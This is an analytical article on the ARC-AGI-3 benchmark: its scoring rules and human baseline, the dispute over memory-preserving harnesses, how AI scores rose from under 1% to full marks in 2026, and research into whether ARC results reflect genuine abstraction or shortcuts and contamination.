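ARC Prize has described the maximum level score inconsistently. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a level score of 132%, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* matches the text. It squares the ratio first and says a level can receive "at most 1.15". Two papers that describe the official scoring program, *VISTA* (2026) and *Workspace Optimization* (2026), also apply the cap after squaring.

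An AI therefore gets the maximum for a level once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer doesn't raise its score. The extra marks can make up for a weaker result on another level, but not for an unfinished level. In a five-level game, an AI with the maximum on the first four levels could take almost 20% more actions than the baseline on the last and still score 100% for the game.

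To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible because completing the level at that point would earn only 4%. But the stopped model also can't play the later levels, which carry more weight. A model that starts slowly but would have played well afterwards could therefore lose much more than 4%.

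### Where the human baseline comes from

ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Each participant played about nine games in a 90-minute session and earned $115–140, plus $5 for every game they completed. No one played the same game twice. After 20 minutes on a game, staff asked them to finish, and after 30 they had to stop.

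About ten people tried each game. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level, and sent the other games back to their designers. To set the baseline for a level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took and uses the middle count, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of people completed it.

At launch, the baseline was the second-best player's number of actions. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed it to the median and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that luck had affected the old baseline. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and a wrong guess could put the lowest number of actions out of reach. Under the old maximum, someone could also beat the baseline easily on every level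 but one and still score below 100%, because the strong levels could not make up for the weak one.

The two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point. The new baseline can have made little difference on the hardest levels, because when only two or three people complete a level, the median player under ARC Prize's rule is also the second best. If all ten complete it, the baseline moves from second place to sixth.

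ARC Prize also published new versions of fifteen public games on the same day, which changed the number of actions people needed. *Workspace Optimization* therefore treats results from before and after 14 April as coming from different versions of the test.

### Do humans score 100%?

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the launch results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The AI figure is an RHAE score, but the human figure means that at least two people completed each game. This was guaranteed because ARC Prize had removed or revised the games that failed that test. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned at the time that people and machines were not on the same scale.

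Individual testers did much less well. ARC Prize lists how many people played and completed each of the 25 public games. All ten players completed r11l, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35. The list adds up to 145 completions in 342 plays, or 42%. The public games are the easier ones, and ARC Prize did not count an attempt if the player gave up within the first 30 actions.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the same kind of records to estimate that the average human tester had an RHAE score of 48%. OpenAI had a reason to prefer a low figure, since it was arguing that the official test made its models look worse than they were. But 48% fits well with the number of people who completed the games, given that RHAE also gives some credit for unfinished games and takes some away for slow play. In *momom2's shortform*, a critic on the forum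 LessWrong had read a range of 40–80% off ARC Prize's graphs.

A person who completes every level but always takes one and a half times as many actions as the baseline scores only 44%. To reach 100%, a player has to finish all the levels and be about as efficient as the middle finisher. Weaker players have usually dropped out by the late levels, so the baselines there come from the stronger ones. Of the fourteen people who tried the game bp35, only two completed the last level, and the slower of them set its baseline.

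momom2 calls the contrast between 100% and under 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get an impressive result. That is too harsh, because ARC Prize published its rules and the records that others used to check them. The gap at launch was also real. If the average person scored 48%, or even half that on the harder hidden games, people were still far ahead of every model ARC Prize tested.

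The human figure matters more now that models score highly. ARC Prize has since worded its main claim more carefully, as "100% solvable by humans", and defines a perfect AI score as completing every level at the median baseline or better. By that standard, a model that scored 60% on the public games would fall short of the human baseline but would play better than the average person who came to the testing centre.

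### Is it fair to count actions but not thinking?

ARC Prize doesn't count the reasoning, programming or checking that a model does between actions. Its paper *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* argues that computing cost measures the resources a system used, while the number of actions measures the experience it needed. People and machines think in such different ways that their thinking is hard to compare, but a key press is the same for both. Actions can also be risky or expensive outside a game, so it is useful to know whether a system can learn from a few.

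This is close to Chollet's formula, which leaves out computation too. But actions are an imperfect measure of experience, because some teach the player a great deal and others only carry out a plan it has already made. ARC Prize partly allows for this by comparing the player's actions on each level with a human baseline, since people also have to walk the length of a long corridor. momom2 objects that the baseline is close to the shortest solution on some levels and far from it on others, so very different play can earn the same score. *Witness* (2026), which uses RHAE for a different set of puzzles, deals with this by also comparing players with the shortest solution.

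People and models also have different reasons to save actions. A person who wonders what a key does will normally press it, because this takes a second and carries no penalty. ARC Prize paid its testers for completing games but didn't reward them for using few moves. A model can instead reason for thousands of words about what the key might do.

Some systems take this much further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. Once the program is accurate, the model can try any number of moves in it without using an action in the game. The system in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) similarly wrote its own search programs and carried out whole sequences of moves. In one run it completed 143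 of the 183 public levels and got the maximum score on 62% of those.

ARC Prize's testers had no computer to program and no scratch pad. A person who could test every plan in a perfect copy of the game would also need fewer actions. But the system has to discover the rules before it can write them down, and it can discover them only by playing. Counting actions is therefore a fair way to compare how much of a game players have to see before they understand it, but a less fair way to compare how well they plan, because unlimited computation helps most with planning.

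ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots cost alongside score, as ARC Prize did for the static puzzles, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports token use as well as RHAE. One run of GPT-6 Astra at its maximum setting on the 55 semi-private games cost ARC Prize $17,332, or about $315 per game. Human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus the $5 bonus if they completed it.

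ARC Prize suggests that the energy used by a person's brain is a closer comparison than the person's pay, and prices that energy at less than a tenth of a cent per game. But the price of using a model covers computers and staff as well as electricity, so pay is probably the better match. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and cost roughly twenty times as much as a person.

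## How did AI go from under 1% to full marks on ARC-AGI-3 within a year?

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, every AI model scored below 1%. Less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% using memory features that OpenAI had designed. With the plainer software that ARC Prize had been using, it scored 62.7%. The models had become much better at the games, but the result also depended heavily on how much a model could remember from one move to the next.

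The table shows RHAE scores on the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same minimal software for every model, while the Provider Adapter uses memory features from the model's maker.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
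| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of these figures come from ARC Prize, but the Standard scores of the last three models come from Faisal. ARC Prize's list of results doesn't specify the harness, but Fable 5.2's 97.7% presumably comes from the Provider Adapter, since its Standard score is 81.2%.

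### The first scores

At launch, ARC Prize gave the models no tools, but each turn's input included the model's previous reply, so the model could carry notes forward.

Published scores for these first tests differ because ARC Prize changed the scoring about three weeks later. The Decoder reports the original scores, measured against the second-best player, while the 20 April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* reports scores measured against the median player.

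| Model | Original scoring | Revised scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The 0.26% that ARC Prize announced for "frontier AI" matches GPT-5.4's original score, which wasn't the highest. The new rules were more lenient, so they can't explain why GPT-5.4's score went down. The differences between these models hardly matter. A model that completes only the first level of a six-level game, as efficiently as a person, earns 1/21 of the marks for that game, which adds less than 0.09 percentage points to its total over 55 games. Opus 4.6 could score 0.50% by completing about six first levels this way.

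### What went wrong in the games

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which ARC Prize tested that spring, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. To find out why, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of the two models on the public games for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Its staff wrote out a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and then checked the findings by hand.

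The most common failure was that a model noticed what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern shown in the corner. By its sixth action, Opus had seen that one key turned the container and another applied the paint. It never combined these observations into a plan and scored 0% on the game.

The models also mistook new games for old ones, although the designers had tried to avoid any resemblance. In ls20, the player changes a symbol until it matches an object, but GPT-5.5 identified the game as *Breakout*. The models misidentified other games as *Tetris*, *Frogger* or *Sokoban*, and wasted actions testing the rules of those older games.

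Even success could mislead a model. The first level of ka59 was easy enough that Opus completed it in 37 actions despite its mistaken hypothesis that a click teleported its character. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on each target and never recovered.

The two models had somewhat different weaknesses. Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory, often a wrong one, and act on it. GPT-5.5 thought of more possibilities, including correct ones, but did not commit to them. In ar25 it recognised that movements were mirrored, but then considered *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* and the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the official test, so ARC Prize studied separate runs where the model was encouraged to describe its thinking. Those descriptions may not match what GPT-5.5 was doing in the official test.

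Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% around the beginning of June, the best result at the time, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The test cost over $10,000. ARC Prize also changed its prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward, which gave later models a clearer hint to keep notes.

### Two jumps in July

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later. In The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's higher score to stronger logical reasoning. Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before. It solved five games that no earlier model had solved, four of them at least as efficiently as people.

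Anthropic did not explain the improvement. The Decoder points out that the company developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by a much smaller margin on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result might be an isolated lapse, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games.

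### What OpenAI changed

Sol's low score surprised OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished *Pokémon FireRed*. When OpenAI examined the replays, it found that the official harness made Sol lose earlier information in two ways.

The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. For example, a model might work out on its tenth move that a certain tile rotates a symbol, and plan to step on the tile twice. On its eleventh move it could see that it had moved left, along with any short note it had written, but not the reasoning behind the plan, so it would have to work the game out again.

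The harness also cut off the beginning of the record whenever the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record has room for only about 42 pictures, hardly more than the 37 actions that Opus 4.7 needed for one easy level. After that, a model would lose its first discoveries unless it had left notes about them.

On 29 July OpenAI published an experiment with two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool:

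1. **Retained reasoning** keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so it can read its earlier thoughts before choosing the next action.
2. **Compaction** summarises the conversation when it becomes too long. The model continues from the summary instead of losing the oldest part.

Once Sol could see its earlier reasoning, it spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies. With both settings on, its score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

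The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score is from the public games, which are easier than the semi-private games used for Opus 5's. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If its 38.3% fell in the same proportion, it would get about 22% on the semi-private games, less than Opus 5. OpenAI's experiment is good evidence that the official harness had lowered Sol's score, but not that Sol played better than Opus 5.

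### Should every model get the same harness?

ARC Prize had kept its harness simple because it wanted the official scores to show how close models were to general intelligence. It thought a generally intelligent system would not need software built for the task. Such software can contain a good deal of its designer's understanding of the games. Using the same harness for every model also means that differences in score reflect differences between models, at least in principle.

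Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses while they could see only three of the public games. With a Duke University team's harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, but stayed at 0% on bp35. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize takes this as clear evidence that success with a specially made harness does not carry over to new games. That seems too strong, because neither game was among the three the researchers could see, and the harness still worked on one of them.

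The Duke harness also gave the model a memory, a record of past actions and pictures that it could search with Python code. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from this memory rather than from the designers' knowledge of the games.

OpenAI argued that a test always measures a model together with the software and settings around it. It had trained its models to keep their earlier reasoning, and customers used them that way, so a harness that deleted the reasoning tested a setup nobody would use in practice. Critics also suspected that ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the common harness had not given the two companies' models the same features.

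Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's case. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He had no objection to general settings that a company made available to all its customers and had not developed for ARC-AGI-3. Different settings might make companies' results less comparable, but he thought this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

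This seems the right place to draw the line, especially for comparisons with people. ARC Prize's human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and nobody would call that outside help. The Standard harness instead measures how well a model does when it must decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize now reports both results.

### Harnesses made for the test

Other developers had meanwhile built the kind of harness that Chollet ruled out. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists their scores on the public games, which the developers report themselves. A harness from the Duke team stood at 50.2% in March, before the official launch. By July, three harnesses had reached 99% or more:

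| Harness | Date in 2026 | Score on the public games | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| baseline1 | 15 July | 99.0% | $400 |
| Retrodict | 19 July | 99.9% | $654 |
| Tycho | 29 July | 100% | $2,986 |

All three make a model test its ideas about a game before relying on them. With Retrodict, for example, the model must propose rules that reproduce everything it has seen so far before it can take more actions. In baseline1, the model writes the rules as a Python program, checks them and uses the program to plan. Baseline1 cost $16 per game, about what ARC Prize paid a human tester.

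The harness by Zeng and colleagues, which also has a model write the rules as a program, got about 99% using Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. They ran every game with Opus 4.8, then used Fable 5 to replay any game that scored below 80% and kept the better result. This makes their score somewhat generous, because human testers got only one attempt at each game. The score also comes from the public games, which developers could study and which are easier than the hidden ones. Still, Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's harness, and easier games alone are unlikely to explain the gap.

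ARC Prize expected the most general of these ideas to be built into commercial models, as it had expected of refinement loops. Something similar had happened with step-by-step working, which researchers first used prompts to make models write out and OpenAI later built into o1.

### How GPT-6 Astra solved the games

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September. *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with both harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons. The costs are for all 55 games, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

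| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

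News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra had used the Provider Adapter and Sol the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage made the same comparison. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in eight weeks. Better memory can't account for all of it, because Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games with retained reasoning and compaction, while Astra got nearly everything right on the harder ones.

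The harness accounts for much of the difference between Astra's two scores. TNW points out that Astra did better with its reasoning turned off in the Provider Adapter than at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. If that setting really turns off private reasoning, the adapter had little of it to preserve, so most of the gain at that setting must have come from how the adapter kept the rest of the conversation.

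The lowest score in the table may have a similar explanation. In the Standard harness, Astra did worse with a little private reasoning than with none. A model loses the working it does in private but can carry forward what it writes in the visible reply. ARC Prize does not establish whether this explains the score.

Astra kept its notes in a very compact notation of its own. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" meant that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Another note listed, in order, which mechanisms to lengthen or shorten and by how much. Astra also wrote down how objects affected one another, where the controls were and which plans it had not finished. Other models had kept similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's more precise and more compact. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had often noticed similar facts about a game without turning them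 into usable rules.

These notes are only part of the explanation for the 99.9%, since the Provider Adapter also preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't see.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected an AI that could finish the games to still need more exploration than people. The best models tended either to fail to understand a game or, once they understood it, to play it about as efficiently as a person.

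ARC Prize also ran Astra in a more elaborate harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added one for fighting and another to predict the patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Astra devised on its own many of the tools that harness builders had spent the summer designing. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

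Despite these results, ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. It had warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, and noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### The standings in December

Google and Anthropic soon caught up. In October, Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the Provider Adapter but only 49.8% with the Standard harness. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on the semi-private games, also with the adapter.

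With the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads at 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%, according to Faisal. The leading models' adapter scores are now so close that they are of little use for ranking the models. Their Standard scores still differ, but partly because some models take better notes for themselves.

Full marks are also rarer than the top of the table suggests. In ARC Prize's list, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.81% respectively, so doing well on static puzzles is evidently not enough to do well on ARC-AGI-3. The list doesn't specify the harness, so some of these models might have done better with more help remembering.

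### The offline competition

The yearly competition had a separate track for ARC-AGI-3, in which entries also ran offline on limited hardware. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered $700,000 to the first eligible entry to score 100%.

Tufa Labs led at the end of June with a system called The Duck. The company had won the 2025 preview with a score of 12.58% on three hidden games. The Duck used Qwen 3.6 27B, a language model small enough to run on the competition's computer. The model could look at the game as a picture or as a grid of text, and wrote short Python programs to examine it and choose actions. The system dropped old messages to make room for new observations, much like the official harness that OpenAI criticised a month later.

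Tufa Labs found that its handmade tools hurt the model's performance, and that the model did better when it could improvise. Most of the team's gains came from better models and from letting the model see pictures. The third-placed entrant built a system that could generate several possible actions and choose between them, but ARC Prize reports that his best run had all the additional machinery turned off. He also found that results on the public games were a poor guide to results on the hidden ones.

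By the end of the competition in November, Tufa Labs had raised its score to 72.56% and won the track, but nobody claimed the $700,000. Fields Model, the winner on ARC-AGI-2, came second.

Frieder reports 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using one graphics processor for nine hours. The system is related to his ARC-AGI-2 solver and uses the same language model, but it relies on files for memory. Each agent tries a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules, then records which rules it has confirmed, which ideas it has ruled out and any programs it may reuse. The files are still available when the conversation gets too long for the model to read. Frieder did not train the model on the hidden games, so everything it learned about them during play was in the conversation or those files.

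## Do high ARC scores show abstraction or new shortcuts?

Chollet designed ARC so that developers could not get a high score by building in knowledge or adding practice, as they can with a game. Commercial models now solve nearly all the hidden static puzzles, but they may have practiced on so many similar puzzles that they had little left to work out. They may also reach correct answers through accidental patterns instead of the intended rules. These doubts are separate, because a model could find the intended rules even after heavy practice, or miss them without any.

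### Preparing for puzzles nobody has leaked

A developer can prepare a model for hidden puzzles without ever seeing them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do it:

1. A model writes new puzzles of the same kind.
2. It tries to solve them, writing out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the answers.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then starts again.

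A model trained on millions of puzzles has probably practised on something close to any hidden puzzle. NVARC's practice puzzles were an openly documented example of training on this scale.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes leaked test questions from contamination through practice on similar ones. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 the next one can be routine. Hiding the test questions prevents leaks but does little against practice if the hidden questions resemble the public ones. ARC Prize thinks the public and hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 were similar enough for practice to help, and that leading models have benefited from it. It could not tell whether developers had intended this.

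### Gemini and the colour code

ARC Prize's main published evidence that models have seen ARC material in training is a line that Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote while solving a puzzle: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The model had received only grids of digits, and according to ARC Prize, its prompt did not mention ARC or include a key matching digits to colours. In ARC's colour code, 3 is green and 6 is magenta. Someone who knew the ten colours but had to guess their digits would get both right about once in 90 tries. Gemini was therefore almost certainly trained on ARC material, and the grids alone were enough for it to use ARC's colour code.

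This is weaker evidence of practice, because a model could learn the colour code from programs, papers and blog posts about ARC without solving a single puzzle. Knowing the code hardly helps, since a rule such as "copy out the largest shape" is the same whatever the colours are called. The line also doesn't suggest that Gemini had seen any hidden puzzles. Chollet and colleagues believe familiarity with ARC helps models solve it, but acknowledge they can't say how much.

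*ARC-AGI-3* also contains some evidence that familiarity with ARC is not enough and that a model has to work through each puzzle. In March 2026, the latest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without reasoning first, although their training text presumably included plenty of ARC material. But developers train models to reason in a later stage, which could have included ARC-like puzzles.

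### What rules do models give for their answers?

Researchers suspected long before this that a solver could produce the right grid for the wrong reason. In 2023 Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published ConceptARC, a set of simple puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test inputs apiece, so a solver has to apply the concept in many variations. According to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), people solved 91% of the 480 test inputs, a winning program from ARC's Kaggle competition solved 52%, and GPT-4 solved 25%.

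Two years later, o3 did about as well as people. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) therefore asked three models to state the rule behind each answer. They compared the models' rules with rules that people had written for the 2023 study, and sorted them all into three groups: rules the designers intended, unintended rules that still fit the examples, and rules that don't fit the examples.

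In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the digits that occurred least often, sorted them and took the second smallest, which happened to be correct. In another, the task is to find the shape at the bottom of a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This worked on the examples because the other shapes partly covered the bottom one, but it would fail if the bottom shape were solid and mostly visible.

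The table gives the results when the models could use Python. The models' rules in the third column come from text, whereas people saw only images.

| Solver | Correct grids, text | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, images | Intended rule given, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27.2% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27.6% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
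| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 18.6% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| People | – | 7.3% | 73.0% | – |

The 73% for people counts only first attempts, which may be why it is lower than the 91% reported in 2023.

With text, the score overstated how humanlike the models were, since up to about a quarter of their correct answers came with the wrong rule. With images, it understated how often they found the intended rule. Gemini gave that rule four times as often as it produced the right grid. Models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, and one wrong cell is enough to fail.

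The difference between models and people is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers couldn't classify 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers, often because they were unclear or missing. Excluding those rules raises the human shortcut rate to about 9%. Counting them all as shortcuts would raise it to 26%, roughly the same as for o3. A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the answer, although the rules matched the models' grids in more than 90% of cases. When the researchers ran the models three times on a smaller set, only a little over half of the rules fell into the same group every time, so a shortcut was often one of several ideas a model might have come up with rather than a fixed misunderstanding.

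People might use similar shortcuts if they had to work from digits. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this, but reply that others had used high scores on this same format to claim that models reason with humanlike abstractions. That is a fair reply to those claims, but Chollet's definition depends less on whether a rule is humanlike than on whether it works in new situations. Some of these rules were reasonable guesses, because someone who sees only digits has no reason to assume that their order is meaningless. Claude's rule for the pile of shapes is a clearer failure, because it had nothing to do with digits and would not work on similar puzzles.

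### Replacing the digits with symbols

The same team tested whether models had become too dependent on ARC's format. They gave GPT-5.2 the public evaluation puzzles with each digit replaced by a symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark and so on, but otherwise unchanged. Its score, averaged over two runs, fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

Beger and colleagues attribute the drop to training on ARC puzzles. That may be right, but models have also seen many grids of digits elsewhere, such as in spreadsheets and programming exercises, and have rarely seen grids of punctuation marks. Researchers could separate the two explanations by making the same substitution in grid problems unrelated to ARC. If scores fell just as much, ARC training would not explain the drop. GPT-5.2 still kept more than four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so most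 of its success did not depend on the digits.

### Using one rule in five ways

Someone who has understood the rule "copy out the largest shape" can do more with it than fill in one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five other uses of a rule on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1:

- writing a program that carries out the rule
- judging which of five pairs of grids follow it
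- making up a new pair that follows it
- repairing a pair that breaks it
- working backwards from an output to a possible input.

They tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. The three American models solved 84–89% of the puzzles on the ordinary test. But the five models passed all five further tests on only 21–58% of puzzles, 25 to 52 percentage points below their ordinary scores. In one case, GPT-5.4 solved the puzzle but failed every other test of the same rule.

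Much of this drop would occur even if the models understood the rules fairly well. A model that passed each test 85% of the time, with failures at random, would pass all five only 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues also found that models often contradicted rules for which they had written correct programs, which is harder to explain by chance. But each test took place in a new conversation, so the model couldn't see its program and had to work out the rule again, whereas a person would remember it.

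The team also made 50 new puzzles, on which the models passed all five tests only 1–8% of the time, as one would expect if practice on the public puzzles had helped. But the new puzzles were also harder, somewhere between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 by the team's estimate, and most models ran at low reasoning settings. The team checked only that at least one of two or three colleagues could solve each puzzle in the ordinary way, so without human scores on all five tests, we can't tell how far below people the models were.

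### Sixteen hundred new puzzles

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues published a much larger set in *ConceptARC at Scale* (November 2026). They wrote a program that generates puzzles for ConceptARC's 16 concepts, and reviewed 1,600 of the puzzles by hand. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test inputs. Eight reasoning models with publicly available weights solved 31% of the test inputs on average, compared with 54% on the original ConceptARC.

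The original puzzles had been public since 2023, so contamination could explain the difference. The new puzzles may also be harder. In the counting puzzles, for example, the solver has to draw the answer as coloured stripes over the input instead of as a separate bar. The paper gives no human scores that would show which explanation is right.

The results on each puzzle's ten test inputs are more informative. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of all the inputs. It got at least one right on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%. If it understood each puzzle either completely or not at all, it would have got all ten right on about 63% of puzzles. If it had an independent 63% chance on every input, it would have got all ten right on about 1%. The model seems to fall between these two cases. Some of its rules were probably only partly right, but slips matter too. A model that had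 the right rule but a 10% chance of making a mistake on each grid would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained small vision networks from scratch on the examples. With three examples per puzzle, one network got all ten inputs right on 2% of puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so on 58%, well above any of the reasoning models. The network could therefore represent most of these rules, but it needed far more examples than the three that the designers considered sufficient. It learned inefficiently, and an ordinary score on three examples would not show that more examples could improve its performance.

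The study's best evidence of abstraction comes from inside the models, which turn each puzzle into long lists of numbers as they read it. In Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that shared an operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, tended to have similar lists even if they looked different. A puzzle's list was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation in 73% of comparisons. Chance would give 50%, and similarity in appearance alone gave 60%. When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure was still 72%.

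So the model grouped puzzles by something more abstract than their appearance, though more by operation than by concepts such as "inside and outside". This doesn't show that it used the grouping to find its answers. To test that, researchers would have to alter the numbers and see whether the answers changed accordingly.

### Were the failures failures of perception?

If models did badly on ARC because they misread the grids, low scores were weak evidence about their reasoning, and a later rise might partly reflect better perception. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, using three sets of visual puzzles similar to ARC. They had a model describe each picture separately in words, so that it could not compare pictures at this stage, and then gave it the descriptions along with the puzzle.

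| Puzzles | Model | Pictures only | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, with small ARC-style grids | GPT-4o | 8% | 20% |
| Bongard-LOGO, sorting line drawings by a shared concept | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE, finding which objects activate a board | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

When GPT-4o wrote the picture descriptions for the weaker LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA's score on ACRE rose to 82.5%. GPT-4o scored 93% by itself, so most of the difference between the two models on this test came from how well they described the pictures. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and traced about 80% of failures to perception.

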